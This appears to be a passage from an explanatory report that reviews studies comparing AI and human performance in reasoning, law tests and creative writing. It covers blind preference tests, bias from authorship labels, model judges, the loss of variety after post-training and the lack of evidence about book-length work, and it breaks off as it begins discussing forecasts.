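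Human judges make both kinds of mistakes too. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) compared judges with GPT-4o, by then an old model, on deciding which state's law should govern a case. One judge suggested that a defendant might have been living in Nebraska because of imprisonment, although according to the file both parties had lived there all their lives. GPT-4o made most of its legal errors when applying flexible standards, which leave more to judgement than fixed rules do. Some apparent errors by judges and by GPT-4o may have been deliberate attempts to avoid an unfair result, such as a cap on damages. Those decisions would be wrong as deductions from the letter of the law, but a lawyer might not consider them failures.

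### Average people and trained logicians

The best models are better than average people at working out what strictly follows from explicit premises. Their lead on the card test is too large to be an accident of one study, and the best models of 2025 had already lost most of the belief bias that people still show.

There is less evidence about trained reasoners. Lampinen and colleagues cite research in which mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved the abstract card test less than half the time. The chatbots scored much higher in English, but the research shows how mathematicians handle a quick puzzle, not how well they can reason when they are careful. A logician working carefully on paper should get every syllogism right, so a model could at best match that score.

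The law school test has the same ceiling. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, answered all 77 questions correctly on an April 2025 test that became public after its training data ended, and GPT-5 missed one. The median score of students admitted to Harvard Law School is 174 out of 180. A few people get 180, including the expert who checked some of Ku's training material, so the models matched the best test takers but did not surpass them. Their task was easier than a lawyer's in one respect, because the test writers had already decided which of five answers was right.

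Nobody has shown that AI beats trained logicians or experienced lawyers at arguments where the meaning is in doubt, and such a contest would be hard to score. When two practising lawyers graded the same answers for *LegalScope*, their agreement on whether the arguments were valid was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI grader's scores correlated closely with the lawyers' on exam questions (0.91) but only weakly on real cases (0.31).

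## Blind comparisons of AI and human creative writing

Readers who disagree about a story have no source they can consult to settle the question, so researchers run blind pairwise comparisons and count how often judges pick the human's text and the AI's. The human and the AI usually get the same assignment, and researchers shuffle the order of the texts in case judges favour the one they read first. The AI's preference rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

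### From preference rates to ratings

Chess organisations have a standard formula that relates results to rating points, and it works for texts too. If the AI wins a share p of the comparisons, its lead in rating points is

400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

At 50% the lead is zero. Three rates that come up below convert as follows:

| Preference rate | Calculation | Rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 400 × log₁₀(54 / 46) | 28 points |
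| 62% | 400 × log₁₀(62 / 38) | 85 points |
| 82.7% | 400 × log₁₀(82.7 / 17.3) | 272 points |

A chess player would barely notice a 28-point rating lead, since the weaker player still scores 46 points in every 100 games. Under the formula, the same gain in expected score takes more rating points as the lead grows. Going from 50% to 54% takes 28 rating points, while going from 90% to 94% takes 96.

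The rates in the table can't be ranked against each other because they come from different judges reading different texts. The 54% comes from newspaper readers who compared Claude's writing with that of famous authors, and the 62% from trained writers who compared the writing of a version of GPT-4o with that of other trained writers. The GPT-4o version didn't necessarily write better than Claude, since a graduate student is probably easier to beat than a famous author like Cormac McCarthy.

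A preference rate also doesn't measure how much better the winner is. A story wins 100% of the time if every judge finds it very slightly better, but about 50% of the time if half the judges love it and the other half dislike it.

### Imitating fifty authors

Two papers report the most thorough contest between AI and trained writers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) gives an analysis revised in November 2026. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports an earlier analysis and interviews with the writers.

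The task was to imitate one of 50 well-known authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. For each author, doctoral students in English helped prepare 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of another passage. The contestants wrote their own version of that passage in up to 450 words. One assignment, based on a novel by Ottessa Moshfegh, was to write 250 words about a narrator who keeps rewatching footage of the 11 September attacks.

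All but one of the 28 human writers were students or graduates of master's programmes in creative writing, including the Iowa Writers' Workshop. They chose which authors to imitate, had no time limit and earned $75 per passage. For each author, three of the writers wrote one passage each, which gave 150 human texts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and each wrote one passage per author.

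The same 28 writers then served as expert judges, but never judged their own work. The lay judges were college-educated people from Britain and the United States. In the January 2026 paper, three experts and five lay judges assessed each pair, and the majority decided. Experts preferred the human text in 124 of 150 pairs (82.7%), while lay judges preferred it in 44%.

The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Experts now preferred the AI text in 62.2% of pairs (56 of 90), and lay judges in 68.9%. The change was even larger when judges saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. Experts then chose the AI text 81.1% of the time, up from 28.0%.

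The latest version of the first paper has 516 lay judges instead of 131 and analyses each judgment instead of majority votes. It reports odds ratios, which can easily mislead because they divide the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one, giving the square of the ordinary odds. For experts judging quality after fine-tuning, the ratio is 1.87, so the ordinary odds are its square root, about 1.37, and experts chose the AI text about 58% of the time. The last column of the table converts the other ratios in the same way.

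| Judges and AI texts | AI won the majority vote | AI won a single judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, prompted models | 17.3% | 27% |
| Experts, fine-tuned models | 62.2% | 58% |
| Lay judges, prompted models | 56.0% | 57% |
| Lay judges, fine-tuned models | 68.9% | 70% |

Majority voting made both expert results look more one-sided than the individual judgments were. If three judges each independently pick the human text 73% of the time, the majority will pick it about 82% of the time. Based on individual judgments, the human writers' lead over prompted models falls from 272 rating points to about 175, and the fine-tuned models' lead over the human writers falls from 85 to about 55.

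The reversal holds in the new analysis, but it depends on only 30 AI passages, one from each fine-tuned model. The researchers paired each passage with three human ones. The prompted texts came from three models imitating 50 authors, so the two conditions differed in more than fine-tuning.

More importantly, imitation may not be a fair test of a writer. Chakrabarty and Dhillon defend it, rightly noting that young writers have always learned by imitating others and that even a short passage requires original choices of words and rhythm. But predicting what a particular author would write is very close to what a language model does in training, and the human contestants would probably do better in their own voices. The quality contest also didn't compare the AI with Atwood or Han themselves, because the researchers left out their original passages in case judges recognised them.

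### What fine-tuning changed

The researchers turned each author's books into training examples in four steps:

1. They bought the e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o wrote a description of what happens in each passage.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to turn a description, a word count and the author's name back into the author's actual passage.
4. They kept the passage that the contestants had to imitate out of the training data, and then gave the model its description.

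The researchers checked that none of the resulting texts repeated the original passage word for word, and the overlap in wording was low.

Fine-tuning removed most of the signs that a machine had written the text. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Judges tended to reject prompted texts that Pangram rated as more AI-like, but this link disappeared after fine-tuning.

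Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link among the prompted texts, and three measured features of style together accounted for about a quarter. Judges evidently also reacted to things the researchers didn't measure.

One pair of passages imitated Marilynne Robinson on longing and absence. An expert judge preferred the fine-tuned model's version for its rhythm, quoting a series of short clauses that begins "The wind was dying, the sun was sinking". The judge thought the human version's rhythm was weaker, especially in the opening line and the leaps between ideas that follow.

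These results suggest that GPT-4o's usual style came from its post-training rather than a lack of ability. Pretraining had already exposed the model to a huge range of styles, and a modest amount of further training was enough to make it write in one of them. Training on authors with more books didn't produce better results, which also suggests that the model was not learning to write from scratch.

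The median cost of fine-tuning and generating the text was $81 per author. At the rate the human contestants earned, 100,000 words would cost $25,000, so the AI text was 99.7% cheaper. But the $81 covers only raw text. Someone would still have to plan a book, fit the passages together and edit them.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are also far behind the models of December 2026. The experts' strong preference for human writing over prompted AI is therefore weak evidence of how well a current model could write with the same instructions.

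### The New York Times quiz

In March 2026, Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson made an online quiz for The New York Times that tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Readers compared five short passages by well-known authors with the model's own versions, which it wrote after being given the originals. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred the AI text.

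The blog post *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* gives the result for each pair:

| Human passage | Readers who chose Claude's version |
|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 48% |

These figures average about 51%, not 54%. The blogger may have copied the figures on a different day, or the 54% may count readers who chose Claude in most pairs. In either case, Claude's lead came entirely from the Sagan passage, which is from a popular science book. On the other four passages, Claude averaged just under 48%.

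With 86,000 readers, the result for each pair is precise, but there were only five pairs, and replacing one could move the average by several points. *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that the Times had Claude choose the human passages, that some of them are not especially good, and that many poetry readers would recognise one of them immediately. FlowingData (2026) adds that such short passages don't require a writer to stay coherent for long.

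*Hot take* rates the human version higher every time and argues that Claude's metaphors don't hold together. Le Guin illustrates the hidden costs of magic with "To light a candle is to cast a shadow", which is literally true. Claude's version has "A fever brought down will rise again somewhere", which isn't true of fevers and needs an explanation that Claude doesn't give. But a commenter on the same post defends Claude's answer to Mantel, a passage about letters with hidden meanings, as "really good" because the passage itself has several hidden meanings.

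### Very short fantasy stories

In August 2025, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a test with eight complete stories, each about 350 words long and involving a demon. Lawrence (2025) explains in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)* that four came from ChatGPT and four from novelists who have sold around 15 million books between them: Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts, Christian Cameron and Lawrence himself.

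Visitors to Lawrence's blog rated the AI stories higher on average, and their favourite was an AI story. They also guessed whether a human or an AI had written each story. The majority was right about three stories, wrong about three and undecided about two. In a similar test two years earlier, the human authors had done better overall.

Lawrence hates the result and calls the test unscientific, but he does not dispute the result. About 3,000 people voted on who had written the first story, but only 1,129 rated the last, and those who stayed may have had different tastes from those who left. Lawrence didn't publish which author got which score, to avoid embarrassing his guests.

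The main weakness is the human comparison group. These authors write long series, and Lawrence chose very short fiction because AI does best at it. *Thing of Things*, a blog that reviewed the stories in *AIs can beat human fiction writers*, found only one of the eight competently written, and it was by a human. The test shows that ChatGPT could beat famous novelists at a form they rarely practise. A contest with specialists in very short fiction would be more informative. However, Lawrence's prompts were simple, and a more careful user might have got better stories from ChatGPT.

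### Japanese endings and other small experiments

*How Creative is AI writing?* (Asano and Bastos, 2026) compared human and AI endings to 25 Japanese stories. Professional and amateur authors wrote the first halves, and each story had four endings: the author's own, one by GPT-4 with minimal instructions, one by GPT-4 with detailed instructions, and one that the author and GPT-4 produced together. Fifty-eight readers, most with a background in literature or creative writing, ranked the four endings of every story in 2024 without knowing where they came from.

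An ending earned 10 points for first place, 7 for second, 4 for third and 1 for last, so an average ending would score 5.5. Dividing the published totals by 25 gives these averages:

| Ending | Average score |
|---|---|
| Author and GPT-4 together | 5.8 |
| Author alone | 5.6 |
| GPT-4, detailed instructions | 5.4 |
| GPT-4, minimal instructions | 5.2 |

Only the gap between the top and bottom rows was clearly larger than chance would explain. The authors' own endings divided readers most, receiving both the highest and the lowest scores. Few readers strongly disliked the jointly written endings.

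The experiment can't show that GPT-4 equalled the human authors, because a test with 58 readers could easily miss a moderate difference. GPT-4 also continued a human-written opening that supplied the characters, setting and tone, and one of the human authors belonged to the research team. The result does show how much instructions can matter, since GPT-4 would have looked worse in a contest that used only the minimal prompt.

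Other small studies disagree on whether AI or human stories are better. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026), 20 people read two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia. The AI stories did slightly better, but one story is too small a sample of Moravia's work. Malecki, Messingschlager and Winkler collected 100 stories from students and 100 from ChatGPT. Their 380 readers found the two sets equally novel and entertaining but were less absorbed in the AI stories. In *Bot or not*, by contrast, 1,498 adults found an AI story better and more absorbing than a human one. Malecki and colleagues used many more stories, so their result is less likely to depend on one unusually good or bad text.

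### Why experts and lay readers disagree

The judges in the imitation contest had to explain each choice. Lay judges mostly praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences. Experts wrote longer explanations, quoted particular lines, and discussed how the narrator's voice or an image contributed to the meaning.

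Experts also agreed with one another much more than lay judges did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, experts' agreement on writing quality ranged from 0.41 to 0.67, and lay judges' from 0.07 to 0.22. The average lay preference of 57% for the AI text therefore came from people who hardly agreed about which passages were better, not from a mild liking that most of them shared.

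Experts may also be better at noticing a style they associate with AI. When models were only prompted, experts and lay judges differed by 38.7 percentage points in how often they preferred the human text. After fine-tuning removed that style, they differed by 6.7 points, with lay judges still favouring the AI text more strongly than experts did. This smaller difference was not statistically significant in the January paper, but it was in the latest version, which has a larger sample.

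Some of the experts' original preference may therefore have been a dislike of AI writing rather than a judgment of quality. The two are hard to separate, because a cliché is a flaw whoever writes it, and a reader who has seen a phrase in many chatbot replies will find it more tiresome than someone reading it for the first time.

In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the journalist Max Read discusses a 2024 study in which lay readers tried to tell human poems from AI ones and were right only 46.6% of the time. The researchers, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, suggested that people found the AI poems easier to understand and mistook the complexity of the human ones for machine-generated incoherence.

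Read goes further and argues that people in such tests first guess which text is human and then prefer it. That could well have happened in the Times quiz, where readers were told that every pair contained an AI text. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in an experiment by Haverals and Martin, described below, people who were told nothing about AI still chose the AI passages slightly more often.

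Many readers liked simple writing long before chatbots existed. A commenter on Read's post recalls that in the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge students poems without their authors' names. The students tended to prefer the mediocre poems and dismissed the difficult ones as incoherent.

Whether to give more weight to ordinary readers or experts depends on the claim. A publisher who wants to know whether AI novels would sell should ask ordinary readers, who buy most books. For the claim that AI writes better than skilled humans, I would give experts more weight, because they agree with each other more and can point to what they are judging. But they may also agree partly because most of them learned to write in similar American programmes. Some also doubted their own judgments. In interviews after the contest, one expert admitted looking mainly for "readability" and worried about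 having picked easier texts over more unusual ones.

In another part of the *Bot or not* research, about 900 people guessed who had written various texts. They were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in the other. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that people who claimed a literary background did worse than others, while those familiar with AI did better.

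### The label "written by AI"

Readers rate the same text lower when they believe an AI wrote it. The University of Michigan's summary *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments with about 27,000 people, run between March 2023 and June 2024. Participants read creative writing by ChatGPT, and those who learned that AI was involved rated it 6.2% lower on average. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the text as a collaboration, but none of these changes reliably reduced the difference.

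Labelling passages as human or AI writing can also reverse which one readers prefer. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways. GPT-4 rewrote the plainest version in 30 of the same styles, such as a dream or a sonnet. The researchers asked 556 people whether Queneau's passage, in translation, or GPT-4's was the better example of each style.

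| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's passage | GPT-4's rating lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 37 points |
| Correct | 47.8% | −15 points |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 81 points |

The passages were the same in every row, so swapping the labels alone changed the ratings by almost 100 points, more than the fine-tuned models' lead over trained writers. Some of the effect may come from Queneau's fame, because the human label included his name.

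Language models were even more biased. When 13 of them judged the same passages, they chose GPT-4's 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones. The bias remained with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". Developers who use a model to grade stories should therefore hide the author's identity from it.

*Bot or not* found that people rated the AI story higher than the human one, but rated either story higher if they thought a human had written it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the published version of the study used six stories and 1,682 readers, so the result no longer depends on a single pair of texts.

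These experiments show that the claim about creative writing involves two questions. The first is whether AI can write better text than people. This needs blind tests, because readers judge the same text differently depending on whether it is labeled as human or AI writing. The second is whether readers will value AI literature as highly as human literature, which blind tests can't answer. Someone who reads a memoir about losing a child cares whether the author lost a child. If the author turns out to be a language model, the reader has good reason to think less of the book, however well it is written.

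Better prose may never be enough to win over readers who care whether a human wrote what they read. But they may care less in practice than their ratings suggest. In *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works*, Johnson (2025) describes a study in which participants said they preferred human stories but spent as much time and money on a story labelled as AI-written as on one labelled as human-written. Chakrabarty and colleagues write that AI books could be much cheaper, so some people may buy them even if they prefer human authors.

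## Originality, variety and length in AI writing

In a blind comparison, a judge usually reads about a page from each side. The judge can't tell from this whether the AI would write nearly the same story for the next reader, or whether it could keep a plot coherent for 300 pages. An AI could therefore win most of these comparisons and still fall short of human writers in originality, variety across many texts, or writing at book length.

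AI could beat many people at creative writing without ever writing the best story. *Creative Writing and AI* (Park, 2026) describes a 2024 student contest at UC Santa Barbara in which three judges read 41 stories without knowing how the entrants had produced them. The four stories written by AI alone all ranked in the middle. A student who had worked with Claude 3 Sonnet won. Most entrants had less than a year's experience of creative writing, so ranking in the middle was not a high standard, but the AI models were also early ones.

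### Originality

The Creativity Index measures a story's originality by searching a huge collection of web text for phrases of five or more words that also appear in the story. Stories with fewer matches score higher. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, cite a study in which professional authors scored 66.2% higher than language models on a measure of this kind, and another in which post-training raised models' novelty above the human average.

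Such scores may have little to do with what readers call creative. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) found a correlation of only 0.07 between the Creativity Index scores of 200 short stories and people's ratings of their creativity. The low correlation makes sense, because a page of random words would get an almost perfect score on the index.

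Psychologists' tests instead compare people's answers to the same task. In the Alternative Uses Task, for example, people list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Models have beaten the average person on this test, as GPT-4 did on the ten-word test. On the ten-word test, though, the top half of people still averaged higher than any model. Thennal D K and Hatzel also cite studies in which models fell far short of expert human writing. According to research cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), the gap between people and models depends on the task, and differences in originality depend more on the prompt than on the model. A single test is therefore unlikely to settle whether people or models are more original.

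A score for a single list also doesn't measure repetition across lists, such as GPT-4's repeated use of "microscope" and "elephant". *CreativityNeuro* (2026) gave the ten-word test to six open models many times and found that each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its answers on average. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent words in all three model families.

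The tests also leave out the later stage, when a writer picks an idea and develops it. Tutone and colleagues add that nobody has proved that high scores correlate with real creativity, even in people.

### Language models as judges

Human readers are slow and expensive, so many researchers have language models grade stories instead. In August 2026 Tutone and colleagues showed that this can go badly wrong. Half of their 200 stories came from amateur writers on the Reddit forum WritingPrompts and half from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and a language model rated every story from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without knowing where it came from. The table gives the average scores for four of these qualities.

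| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Model judge, human stories | Model judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

Chance could explain all the differences in readers' scores in the table. Across all eleven qualities, readers scored the AI stories clearly higher on only two, authenticity and elaboration. The model judge scored the AI stories higher on all eleven and gave every AI story full marks on six. Hiding the author therefore doesn't make a model judge fair, because its scores can still favour a particular style.

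The judge also did poorly on human-written stories alone. Its surprise scores had a correlation of 0.01 with readers' scores, so a story it scored as more surprising was no more likely to surprise a person.

The experiment used a single open model as the judge, and the human and AI stories answered different prompts. A better judge might agree with readers more. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), which tested longer AI stories, an automatic judge's overall scores correlated at 0.55 with human scores but were 5.71 points too high on a 100-point scale. Such a judge may be good enough to compare two versions of a writing program, but not to show that AI writes better than people. A developer who used it as a reward model could train models to write even more like AI.

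### How post-training reduces variety

A model can write less varied stories after post-training even if every story is good. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the people whose ratings developers use. In 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had marked as equally correct, they tended to find the more predictable reply more helpful. The paper measured predictability by the probability a pretrained model gave each reply.

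Zhang and colleagues represent this preference with a number α, which would be zero if raters didn't care how typical a reply was. They estimated it at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. A second number, β, sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its pretrained version. If several answers are equally good and the pretrained model gives one of them the probability p, ideal training makes its new probability proportional to

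p^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Since γ is greater than 1, common answers become more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose a pretrained model knows three plots, readers give each of them 7 out of 10, and the average human story gets 6. If γ is 3, training cubes the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%:

| Plot | Readers' score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lighthouse keeper finds a letter | 7 | 50% | 78% |
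| A couple divide their furniture | 7 | 30% | 17% |
| A dog describes a burglary | 7 | 20% | 5% |

The AI's stories still score higher than the average human story, so a judge who reads only one of them will notice nothing wrong. But the chance that two of its stories share a plot has risen from 38% (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) to 64%. If a magazine ordered ten stories, about eight would feature a lighthouse keeper.

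Averaging the ratings can reduce variety further, because many unusual books divide readers. If half the raters give the dog's story 9 and the other half give it 4, it averages 6.5, and training will favour a story that everybody gives 7.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, tracked how one model's writing changed across the stages of its training. They cut off 3,023 *New Yorker* stories partway through and had four versions of the open model OLMo continue them. The model's style varied from story to story about six times as much as the human authors' did before post-training, and about half as much afterward. Sentences expressing conflict made up about 20% of the human endings, 47% of the pretrained model's and 7.5% of the final model's.

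Post-training therefore removed some variety that was probably worth losing, but it left the model's writing less varied than human writing. The final model also wrote in much the same style whether it was continuing a *New Yorker* story or one from a free self-publishing site. Li and colleagues didn't ask readers whether the endings felt flat, so the results describe measurable features of the text, not its quality.

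The amount of variety a model loses in post-training can vary with the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared versions of OLMo trained with the same methods on different data and found that they lost different amounts of variety.

### Sameness within and between models

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four small current models, using requests as bare as "Write a story". A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of them and a character called Elias in 26.5%. One or more of just eleven words, including "Mara", "clockmaker" and "librarian", appeared in 88.3%. (One of the AI-only entries in the Santa Barbara contest, by an unrelated author, is about Mara and Eli.)

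The name Elias was about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in contemporary novels. But it was rare in OLMo's pretraining text, and fewer than 4% of the stories in its post-training data contained any of the eleven words. This doesn't fully fit the account by Zhang and colleagues, in which training favours whatever was already typical for the pretrained model. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that developers also train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the post-training stories. A few safe stories about lighthouse keepers could then have a large influence.

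Different models also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. A program scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the highest score. For 79% of the requests, a model's own answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

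Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers look more alarming than they should, because any two answers to the same request will share a topic and some vocabulary. Even pairs of answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real.

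Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors about time from 15 newer models and found rivers in 80.5% of them. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody knows how many would do so if asked today. The researchers tried to find out with a small online survey, but suspected that most of the "human" answers had come from AI.

Thennal D K and Hatzel avoided that problem by using human stories posted online between 2014 and 2024. They chose 44 prompts from WritingPrompts, took stories of 200 to 300 words with at least 100 upvotes, and had ten models write stories for the same prompts. Judges read a reference story and picked which of two others had the more similar narrative. When a model had written the reference, the judges picked a different model's story over a human one 91.1% of the time. When a person had written it, they still picked the model's story over another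 person's 72.7% of the time, although only 11 sets of stories tested this.

A larger automated comparison gave the same result. When one of the two candidates had the same kind of author as the reference, the program picked it 30.8% of the time for human stories and usually 80% to 90% of the time for the larger models. An AI story can be close to what many people would write even though AI stories as a group vary far less than human ones. Similarly, an average face looks more like most people than two random people look like each other.

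### Attempts to restore variety

The easiest way to get more varied writing is to change the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model for five answers with a probability for each, its creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as when they asked for one answer at a time. The probabilities may not help, though, because *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers at once without them worked about as well, and sometimes better.

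Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to work out what most models would say and avoid it. Among the answers that could be classified, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories and told them to write something as different as possible. The new stories still resembled one another much more than they resembled human ones. Raising the temperature hardly helped, except in a version of OLMo that had not yet been trained on preferences.

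Changing the model looks more promising:

- *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) trained models to write more varied stories. Human raters who read sets of five stories gave the new method the highest scores for both variety and quality, and its variety score was 31% above that of the next best method.
- Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two answers to the same question coincide, the same calculation as in the three-plot example. Before fine-tuning, three of four models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did on opinion surveys. After enough fine-tuning on human answers, all four were close to the human rate. The researchers tested surveys and computer programs, not fiction.
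- Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Review*, left the model unchanged but had three copies criticise one another's drafts and revise them separately, so that they would not converge on one version. Scores rose from about 3.5 to 4.0 out of 5, but the main judge was GPT-4o, so the gain may partly reflect a model's taste.

Given these results, sameness is probably not a permanent limit of AI writing. The fine-tuned models that imitated famous authors also support this, because stories from thirty models, each trained on a different author, should differ far more than thirty stories from one chatbot. Writers can also avoid much of the sameness by supplying the characters and plot. Sameness matters most when many people give the same few models short requests and accept the first answer.

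### Whole books

A novel has to stay consistent over much more text than any story in these tests, and researchers rarely ask people to read that much. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) had ten models write books averaging 49,000 words. Readers rated the books above 4 out of 5 for coherence, but they read only five passages from one book per model. In *MultiGhostBench* (2026), which used the same method in several languages, AI books scored 4.45 for coherence and 3.73 for engagement.

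Reading samples is a poor way to find contradictions. Suppose a character loses an arm in chapter 3 and plays the piano with both hands in chapter 20. A reader has to see both pages to notice. If the samples make up a twentieth of the book, the chance of seeing both is about 1 in 400 (0.05²). So although the high coherence scores show that the passages made sense, they are weak evidence that the whole books did.

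Developers can try to keep long stories consistent by giving the model organised notes on its characters and world. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* tested such a system on five story openings. Readers gave its stories 84.5 out of 100 overall, compared with 80.1 for stories by a model that worked from all the text written so far. But the full-text model scored slightly higher for coherence, 88 to 86, so the notes seem to have improved the characters and style more than the consistency.

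*The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) argues that the difficulty lies in planning. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it picks possible rhymes before starting the line and builds the line to reach one of them. Researchers at Anthropic showed this by replacing the planned word and watching the line change. But that plan covers only a line or two of verse, whereas a mystery novelist may plant a clue 200 pages before it matters. The best method the paper's author has found is for a person to plan, evaluate and revise with the model.

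The couplet experiment shows that models plan ahead, but not how far they can. The AI that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem kept a far longer text consistent, but it had a proof assistant to catch its errors. An AI novelist would need another model to do this, and models have been less reliable at judging claims about a novel when the evidence is spread across the whole book.

People may also have an advantage in shorter narratives. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes experiments in which people and models told stories based on sequences of film images. The human stories were less predictable and scored higher for coherence. But both measures were calculated with formulas, and readers may not agree with them.

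Prizes and published books are weak evidence about AI working alone, because they usually involve a human author. Rie Kudan won Japan's Akutagawa Prize in January 2024 for a novel and said that about 5% of it quoted ChatGPT word for word. Her win shows that a good novelist can use a chatbot's sentences. The evidence about screenplays is even weaker. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues tested film synopses, which have no dialogue and leave out most of the scenes.

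None of these experiments had readers compare whole novels by AI and by professional novelists. One obvious reason is the reading time. At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word novel takes almost seven hours to read, so having five people read each of 100 novels would take more than 3,300 hours. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that AI surpasses professional novelists at writing novels has no direct support. The short comparisons also can't rule it out for the strongest current models, since most of the published tests used older or smaller ones.

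### Whether the author matters

Some people think that even a flawless AI novel would lack something. Tutone and colleagues point out that whether AI can be as creative as people depends on the definition of creativity. It can if creativity requires only a new, surprising and valuable product, but not if the definition also includes the process and the person.

The argument for including the author starts with Park's claim that people write because they need to make sense of an inner life that would otherwise go unacknowledged, and that AI text can't replace this. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, which Park cites, the fiction writer Ted Chiang describes art as the result of a great many choices and says that someone who types a short prompt makes only a few of them. On this view, the author's experience is part of what gives the words their value, in fiction as well as in a memoir about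 losing a child.

The usual reply is that readers have only the text. Nobody knows who composed the *Iliad*, or whether it was one person, and people still admire it. In 1946 the critics W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley argued that an author's intention is not a proper standard for judging a literary work. The Santa Barbara contest adds some evidence that readers can't always detect a writer's experience in the prose. All three judges felt certain that AI had done much of the work on "Being Ashore is a Trap", a story that a student had written alone over 15 to 30 hours.

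Defenders of authorship can accept that result. A forged letter from a dead friend would lose its value once the recipient learned the truth, even if it matched word for word what the friend would have written, and defenders can say the same of a novel. But many novels are more like the *Iliad* than a private letter, because readers enjoy them without knowing or caring much about the author.

Chiang's argument is harder to apply when a person and an AI write together. Rachel Chang, who won the Santa Barbara contest, asked Claude what a robot would find interesting about stargazing and built a plot from the answers. She wrote a draft in a mixture of Chinese and English, had Claude translate it and add descriptions, and revised the result. She made many of the choices Chiang considers essential, though she didn't write every sentence.

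## Forecasting when AI will pass a human level

Nobody has compared whole novels by AI with novels by professionals, so any date for AI surpassing novelists is a forecast. Forecasters estimate such dates by extending trends in test scores, surveying researchers, running prediction markets and making public bets. The proofs and experiments of 2026 show how accurate some earlier forecasts were.

### Extending a trend in test scores

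To extend a trend, a forecaster collects AI scores on one test over time, fits a curve to them and reads off when the curve reaches the human level. The date can depend heavily on the shape of curve the forecaster chooses.

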